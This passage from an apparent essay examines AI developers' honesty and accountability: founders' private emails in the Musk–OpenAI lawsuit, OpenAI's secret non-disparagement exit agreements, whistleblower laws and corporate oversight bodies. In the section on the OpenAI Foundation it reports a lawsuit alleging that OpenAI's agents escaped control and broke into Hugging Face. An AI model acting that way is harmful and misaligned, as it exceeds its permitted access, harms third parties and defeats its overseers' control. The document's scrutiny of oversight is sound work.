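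The same month, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), is the most useful source because she quotes documents from both sides and notes where they disagree about the facts.

Musk sued for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Following the instructions on the verdict form, they stopped there and never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. The judge adopted their verdict in May 2026.

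Musk said he would appeal. He would normally have to wait until the whole case ended, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal review that follows the case into August, reports that she had not granted the request and that he had not yet filed an appeal. Claims about competition and false advertising were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had appointed a mediator. The headline of International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) refers to an appeal in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

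The verdict depended partly on what Musk should have known. He said he didn't understand the change at OpenAI until 2023, but Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit company in August 2018. Other donors and the public didn't receive that draft, so a finding that Musk had enough warning doesn't show that they did.

### Motives left out

Altman stated the first two premises of the necessity claim in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, six months before OpenAI existed. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

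When the founders announced OpenAI that December, they described a nonprofit that would benefit humanity and had no need to make money for investors. Brockman had told Musk the month before that he wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and talk about humanity winning rather than any one organisation. Musk was less neutral in private, writing in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

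The 2015 email is fairly good evidence that Altman believed the necessity claim and didn't invent it later to defend a rich company. But he was also using the argument to recruit Musk, who feared DeepMind. A month later, he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way. People who later heard that OpenAI had to build AI because nothing else would work might have wanted to know that Altman had suggested delaying a call for regulation, one of the alternatives.

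Money appears more often in the documents from 2017, when the founders realised they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In September, Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In November, he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said publicly that the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

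Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and that he had planned to give $100,000 to its nonprofit arm but never did. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* also reports that Altman gave Brockman a share of Altman's family investment office in 2017, worth $10 million at the time. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman explained the notes as an attempt to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life.

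None of this refutes the necessity claim, because whether racing lowers the total risk doesn't depend on whether the company's president wants a billion dollars. A surgeon paid per operation may be right that a patient needs one, but the patient would be wise to get a second opinion.

The emails also contain a case in which money did affect a judgment about safety. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading researcher, wrote to Musk and Altman about a plan that would have given Musk control of a for-profit OpenAI. To their credit, they caught their own mistake and admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Because they thought their shares were good enough, they had not objected to the control Musk would have over AGI. For most of that summer, an outsider would have been wrong to assume that the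 founders had compared the possible controllers of AGI on the merits.

In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Two days later, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, an associate of Musk's summarised a conversation in which Altman admitted he had lost much of their trust. If people who worked with him every day couldn't tell what he wanted, the public is unlikely to learn it from an essay.

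Google and Meta have had smaller disclosures of this kind. In February 2025, the New York Times reported a memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that the final race to AGI had begun and recommended a sixty-hour week. That April, Google DeepMind published an account of its path to AGI that was mainly about safety research. Court filings in a copyright case revealed that Meta's head of generative AI had told a colleague in 2023 that the company needed to learn to build frontier models and win the race. Neither message is very surprising, since both companies compete openly. But they show that managers can talk to staff about winning even as the company's safety researchers emphasize caution in public.

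### Risks described differently

In January 2016, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from someone who had seen him and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews. The writer warned that publishing everything might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever largely agreed, replying that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress was very sudden, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

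OpenAI's public account of openness was more reassuring. Its founding documents said it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit, and its founders presented openness as a protection against any one company controlling AI. But the plan to share less later was not a complete secret. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though the draft did not mention the recruitment motive.

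OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source AGI, and the email supports that claim. It also suggests that in 2016 OpenAI was sharing its research partly to attract researchers. Some of them may have joined because they thought OpenAI was open on principle.

The founders also shared concerns about concentrated power with each other that they didn't share with the public. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared this fear, but that his terms would let him become a dictator too if he chose. He had proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly.

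In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders thought their organisation might become as dangerous as the rival it was set up to counter. Their doubt weakens the second premise of the necessity claim, that the rivals are worse, because that premise assumes the careful developer knows it is the careful one. The two founders rejected Musk's terms, and OpenAI now cites that rejection as proof that it put the mission first. The public learned of their doubt seven years later, when the founders were in court.

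Anthropic's leaked presentation shows that it described the danger of an AI race differently to investors than to the public. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on documents in which the company sought up to $5 billion from investors to build a model ten times more capable than any then available. Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A month earlier, it had publicly warned about competitive races and said it didn't publish its work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up the field.

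A company can hold both views. If the leaders will be impossible to catch, a safety-minded developer has a strong reason to be among them. But Anthropic described the race to investors as an opportunity and to the public as a hazard. *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that Anthropic needed frontier models for research, but did not disclose that the company expected the winners of the next few years to stay ahead for good. That belief is central to the case for racing, so Anthropic should have included it in its public argument. It has since come closer to stating the belief publicly, in the prospectus that Mowshowitz analysed.

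Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati now runs a competing company, and her word about one conversation isn't proof. But if she is right, even senior people inside a developer can be given a false account of its safety checks, and they may unknowingly approve public summaries that are wrong.

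### Plans concealed

In July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a timetable under which OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Musk had prompted this by forwarding an article about China's ambitions in AI and remarking that it might be "another reason to change course". The public still knew OpenAI as a charity not organised for private gain.

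Talks with Musk about the for-profit company broke down that September. He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others either committed to staying or left to do something on their own. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman also sent word that he wanted to continue with it. On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

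The judge cited this note when she refused to throw out Musk's fraud claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published more of the text and explained that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on terms they never accepted. The extra lines help Brockman because they show that he was working out how to avoid lying. Right after the remark about a lie, he drafted a more honest statement, which began "right now we have these concerns".

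The other lines are harder to explain. Brockman predicted a nasty fight if they turned OpenAI into a business, and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a for-profit. If so, it is odd that Brockman expected Musk to accuse them of dishonesty and thought he would be right.

Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. This is about the closest thing in the documents to an acknowledgement of dirty hands. But he wrote it in private, so it could do no more for the people affected than the secret suffering of Weber's hero.

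In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed business. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there.

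OpenAI has a reasonable case that it needed the money. Musk himself told the company in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it. But whether Musk knew about the plan matters much less to the public than it did to the jury. OpenAI had raised more than $90 million from other donors, and researchers had chosen it over better-paid jobs. Legislators may have worried less about a charity than about another technology company. None of these donors, researchers or legislators could object while the decision was still open.

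OpenAI's announcement said that investors would get a "capped return", but it did not say that the total cap was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would receive what was left only after investors had reached that cap. Altman relied on the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and a reader who knew the figure would probably have found the cap less reassuring.

Another document conflicts more seriously with that essay's promise about the nonprofit's power over the business. In February 2022, a year before the essay, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to "remove" the nonprofit "from formal control". The essay was true when he published it, and he may have dropped the idea by then. The 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit in control, at least formally. Even so, he offered the public a safeguard without mentioning that he had recently considered removing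 it.

Companies have to be able to discuss bad ideas without announcing them. On 6 November 2017, Brockman listed three options: a for-profit company, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting to start something else. A duty to publish every such list would only stop people from writing them. Leaders should have to disclose an option once they start acting on it, for example by presenting it to an investor, or once they give the public an assurance that the option would make false. By this standard, Brockman could keep his notes private in November 2017, but the commercial venture should have been disclosed by March 2018.

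Amodei's message about Gulf investment is a milder case. In July 2025, Wired published a note in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The previous autumn, he had argued in an essay that democracies should lead in AI and keep authoritarian states from overtaking them. In the note, he wrote that the investments would probably enrich dictators. He was not happy about this, but he thought a business could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He also wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money.

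He argued that an investor with no control over the company gets profits but not power. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could seize them or use them as leverage. He also worried that the prospect of further investment would give investors some influence, and said that Anthropic should refuse if they asked for any. He complained that the industry had failed to agree to stay out of the region, which left each company to compete on its own.

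In Austin's terms, this is much nearer to an excuse than Amodei's public essays are. He admitted a real harm and pleaded that competition left him little choice. The public could have judged him better if he had published this reasoning himself. But the secrecy did little lasting damage, because companies have some reason to keep negotiations with investors private, and Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its investors that September. People could still criticise the decision then, though the company had already taken the money.

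Concealing a plan is worse than concealing a motive because it misleads people about what they are judging. Someone who doesn't know that an executive wants to be rich can still examine the argument for racing and find its weak premise. But someone who believed in 2018 that OpenAI would stay a charity was evaluating an organisation that its leaders were already preparing to change. The plan might have been right, but nobody outside could say so or propose an alternative.

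### How far to trust the documents

Both sides in the lawsuit quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller call notes that OpenAI published, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to a philanthropic company, and added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

OpenAI also quoted Musk selectively. In the main text of its March 2024 post, it quoted his 2015 advice to announce a billion dollars of funding so as to "avoid sounding hopeless". It left out his next words, "This is real", though it kept his offer to cover any shortfall. It also cut off Sutskever's sentence on openness before the part about recruitment. A careful reader could still find the full sentence in the emails OpenAI had released, and VentureBeat quoted it from them. In its collection of documents,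 *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, OpenAI invites people to examine the facts for themselves, then accuses Musk of jealousy in the next sentence.

Private messages aren't necessarily franker than public statements. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He may have meant this, but he was writing to a major donor who was about to leave and who cared about both points. His notes to himself had no such audience, so they are better evidence of what he thought that day, but people also write down passing moods and plans that they later abandon.

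The writer's later actions help in judging such messages. In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. That is some evidence that Brockman's remark about the race was more than flattery. But his assurance about the nonprofit looks weaker given that Altman approached Microsoft two months later.

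The most sensitive discussions may have left no record. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Executives who have watched Brockman answer questions about his diary will probably write down less.

The public has seen far more of OpenAI's private documents than of Anthropic's or Google's because a wealthy rival sued OpenAI. The number of embarrassing messages made public from each company is therefore a poor guide to which has been most honest.

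## OpenAI's exit agreements and the freedom of insiders to speak

Employees can reveal a developer's reasoning while a decision is still open, much sooner than a lawsuit can. Outsiders can find gaps in a company's argument for racing, but they haven't seen its unpublished test results or heard what its leaders say about competitors in meetings. When a company keeps this information secret, often only its current and former staff can contradict the official account. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been threatening to take departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise it.

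### What departing employees signed

OpenAI had asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that quotes the clauses. Employees promised never to make disparaging statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. They also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for any damage to OpenAI if they broke either promise. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even admitting the agreement existed violated it.

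By 2019, OpenAI had tied the agreement to vested equity, the stake in the company that employees have already earned by working there. Anyone who refused to sign and promise silence within sixty days could lose that equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign the exit agreement, although this put nearly $2 million at risk. Because he had not signed, he was free to tell people about the choice he had faced.

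In mid-May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned." Several days later, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CNBC reported. Piper published her story on the agreements the same day, 17 May.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised on 18 May for a provision in the exit documents about what he called "potential equity cancellation".

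Four days later, Piper published a second report in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to sign long and complicated papers. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, these occasional sales were the main way for staff to turn their equity into money. Excluding him could have made his stake nearly worthless to him without cancelling it, so Altman's assurance that the company had never taken anyone's equity would still have been true.

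On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce their promises not to criticise it, and said it would remove such promises from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage the other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception probably matters more than the number of people it covers suggests, because someone who can get a company to make a promise in return is likely to be senior, and senior people know most about why a company races.

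### What the executives knew

Altman wrote in his apology, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

The documents Vox published make both statements harder to believe. Altman signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Under those papers, a former employee who didn't sign a release within sixty days lost their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide at its complete discretion who could sell. Kwon signed a separation letter that plainly stated the sixty-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement containing the ban on criticism.

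A signature shows that the signer had the chance to know what a document contained, but busy executives do sign long legal papers without reading them. It is more plausible that Altman did this with the incorporation papers than that Kwon did it with his letter, which was addressed to someone about to lose money. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

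Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements. This is one person's account, given in a case against Altman, but Markov worked at OpenAI at the time.

By Thompson's standard, Altman was responsible whether or not he knew, because he ought to have known, and he accepted this. But his first apology was for the threat to people's equity. It did not mention the secrecy of the agreements or say that people should be free to criticise OpenAI. Neither he nor Kwon claimed that the agreements were necessary. An executive who believes the necessity claim might have argued that public criticism would weaken the most careful developer and help worse ones. Either they did not believe this argument or they did not want to defend it in public.

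### A secret promise of silence

OpenAI's agreement violated second-order publicity because it kept the promise of silence itself secret. Suppose a hundred people leave a developer under such an agreement, and thirty of them think the developer is reckless. If all hundred say nothing, a legislator who has never heard of the agreement will reasonably conclude that few of them are worried. A legislator who knows about the agreement will learn nothing from their silence but won't be misled by it.

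Ordinary confidentiality differs from a promise not to disparage the company because a company can defend it openly. The public knows that AI researchers promise not to reveal model weights or security weaknesses, and most people can see why. A non-disparagement promise also covers opinions about public facts, where there is no technical secret to protect. If OpenAI had announced that it was building a dangerous technology for everyone's benefit and paying its former staff never to criticise the company, the public would have objected, with good reason.

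*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists over 500 people who may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company. When it appeared, only five of them had publicly reported being released. It suggests that former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI should say so, since this would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea comes from technology companies that regularly state that they have received no secret government order, and delete the statement if they receive one.

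Five out of 500 is a poor estimate of how many people OpenAI released. One former employee commented that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the ban secret, so they had to ask the company's permission to mention it. Others may not have bothered to tell anyone they had been released.

The list included people who later worked for the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. One commenter doubted that this mattered, because officials who evaluate AI companies already avoid disparaging them in order to look impartial. Another answered that if an official ever feels obliged to criticise a company, a hidden personal reason not to is "a big deal". The first commenter largely agreed.

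A more serious objection to focusing on these agreements came from a former employee who had signed one and later worked at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. This person had never thought the agreement covered reasonable criticism and said fear of a financial penalty had not affected any decision. Ordinary confidentiality, which covered anything people had seen inside the company, and informal pressure both did more to keep them quiet. A developer can stop collaborating with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

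If this is right, even a confidentiality agreement that a company can defend in public needs an exception for danger. The same commenter recommended an idea by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a developer would mark certain public statements as especially important, such as a promise to pause at a given level of danger, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections. A developer could also mark its claims about rivals. Staff who knew that the leaders privately thought a competitor was equally careful could then say so without revealing how the competitor's models worked.

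### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also asked people to keep secret their promises not to criticise it. Neel Nanda, who worked there for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement for a cash payment. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. It had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and now recognised that this conflicted with its mission. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed. A commenter disputed this, saying that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade people from disclosing that they had signed. McCandlish later replied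 that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, only saying that everyone was now free to mention having signed one. Like OpenAI, it would keep to agreements that bound both sides.

Anthropic treated its employees better than OpenAI did. Nanda received money he had not already earned and could have refused it without losing anything. But the public was no better off, because it could not tell that former employees of either company had promised to be silent. Such agreements weren't universal in the industry. One commenter on the *Canaries* post who had moved from OpenAI to Google's parent company reported only a temporary restriction on soliciting, which normally means recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients.

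### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

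They asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risk after the other channels had failed.

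The last principle is the most contentious, because the employee would judge whether the other channels had failed, and that judgment could be wrong. An overconfident employee might publish something that helped attackers. The signatories partly addressed this concern by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel, if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The company can therefore reduce the risk of leaks by creating a channel that its staff trust.

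Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first there" (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). His claim contradicts the picture of a careful developer that races reluctantly, but ordinary confidentiality still limited the evidence he could give for it.

Other insiders went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 in which their representatives asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto called OpenAI's contracts illegal in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure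 Agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the contracts might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures. The complaint was a clever use of an existing rule, since the agreements could break it even if nothing OpenAI did with its models was illegal. But the rule only protects reporting to a regulator and does not make a reckless training run unlawful.

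### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who trains models or an assistant who takes notes when executives discuss their rivals. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but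 not reports to journalists.

European law protects more people but focuses on reports of lawbreaking. The AI Act extends the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. It also protects people who go public if official channels fail to act or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. But a risk that the Act permits would still be hard to report under the directive, which probably gives little help to someone who works in San Francisco.

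The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category would cover some lawful but dangerous conduct. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, a separate draft by two members of the House would also protect whistleblowers but would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

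None of these measures is well suited to protecting disclosures about a company's reasons for racing. Suppose an employee learns that the chief executive privately believes the company's entry into the race has made catastrophe more likely. The public needs to know this, but it is not a security weakness, and not obviously a specific danger. California's SB 53 might protect an employee in a covered job if the company had misled the public about its own models, but probably not if it had only exaggerated how reckless its rivals were.

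### Warnings and departures in 2026

Legal protection is also hard to use when the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is a warning to current employees.

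Hundreds of employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI by name. They took less risk than the people who signed anonymously in 2024, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. Speaking freely is much harder for someone who thinks the leaders are wrong or dishonest.

Some people resign in order to speak. According to an Infobae headline in September 2026, Amodei had written the same thing as a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. If so, the two agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep building. Someone who gives up a well-paid job over that disagreement, as Kokotajlo did, gives the public a reason to take it seriously. But a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date, while the people who stay see the next model.

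## Whether boards, trusts and outside evaluators can hold leaders to account

An employee who warns about a decision usually can't stop it. At the frontier developers, the job of checking such warnings and acting on them falls to boards, a trust and several teams of outside evaluators. To hold a leader to account, such a body has to get the facts, judge them independently and impose a consequence. Who appoints its members and who can abolish it also matter, because people who owe their seats to a leader may hesitate to displease him. Thompson would add that the body should explain itself to the public.

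### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on it with three outsiders. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and no shareholder could vote them out, so they formally had unusual power over a chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, the other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and on Monday Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.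 Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

OpenAI's old board could judge independently, but it had trouble getting the facts. Helen Toner, an outside director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. The board could fire Altman, the most severe penalty it had, but it couldn't make the firing last, because the staff and Microsoft could rebuild the company elsewhere.

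The directors also failed to defend their decision. They expected employees to give up a great deal of money and offered them only one sentence about candour as a reason. A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors, given what the employees stood to lose, but without one, anyone inclined to support the board had few arguments to make for it.

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. According to the summary, trust had broken down and the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so readers still couldn't tell what Altman had failed to disclose. Altman rejoined the board when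 the summary came out. The directors who oversaw the review had joined under the deal that brought him back, which is a poor arrangement even if the lawyers did their work well.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Only the foundation can appoint and remove those directors.

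Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could contest its recapitalization, and both negotiated terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to protect the charitable assets and give priority to safety. Under Delaware's terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

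The power to halt a release may prove more useful than the power to dismiss Altman did. Employees are much less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a popular chief executive, so a committee could halt a release without destroying the company.

The main weakness in the foundation's oversight is its lack of independence from the company. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so a foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would usually have had to overrule a board they also sat on. Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, but gave it a year to find them.

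The committee also depends on what the company knows. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the foundation and the company over the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and says that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. These are one side's claims, but if OpenAI's managers didn't know they had lost control of their agents, a committee that relied on their reports could hardly have known either.

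Unlike the other overseers, Bonta is neither appointed by OpenAI nor subject to dismissal by it, because California's voters elect the attorney general. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he can ask a judge to change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits. He has had more trouble getting information. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

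### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let it elect and remove some directors. It started with the right to choose one of five, and Anthropic planned to expand this to a majority within about four years. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

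Anthropic's trustees can't halt a training run or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do so, and those directors could face an employee revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, since Anthropic's employees own shares too. But the trustees have nothing to gain from a higher share price, which makes them more independent than most directors.

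Stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic described this as a failsafe, because the design was an experiment and might go wrong. But stockholders could also use it against a trust that is doing its job and costing them money. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as giving the founders special shares that let them largely run the company indefinitely. If they hold that many votes, other investors can hardly assemble a supermajority against their wishes. The trust would then depend on the founders' support, and would be most at risk when it tried to restrain them.

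### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable body. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind sought more legal independence from Google for years, but the talks failed in 2021. Its internal councils review safety, but their members are its own staff.

Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Meta's Oversight Board is more independent, but it decides disputes about what people may post on Meta's platforms and has no authority over how AI models are trained. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023. It had given up that status by May 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also controls. Directors of Meta or SpaceX can advise the leader, question him and resign in protest, but they can't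 remove him.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly in the period shortly before release. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let them work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's and to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

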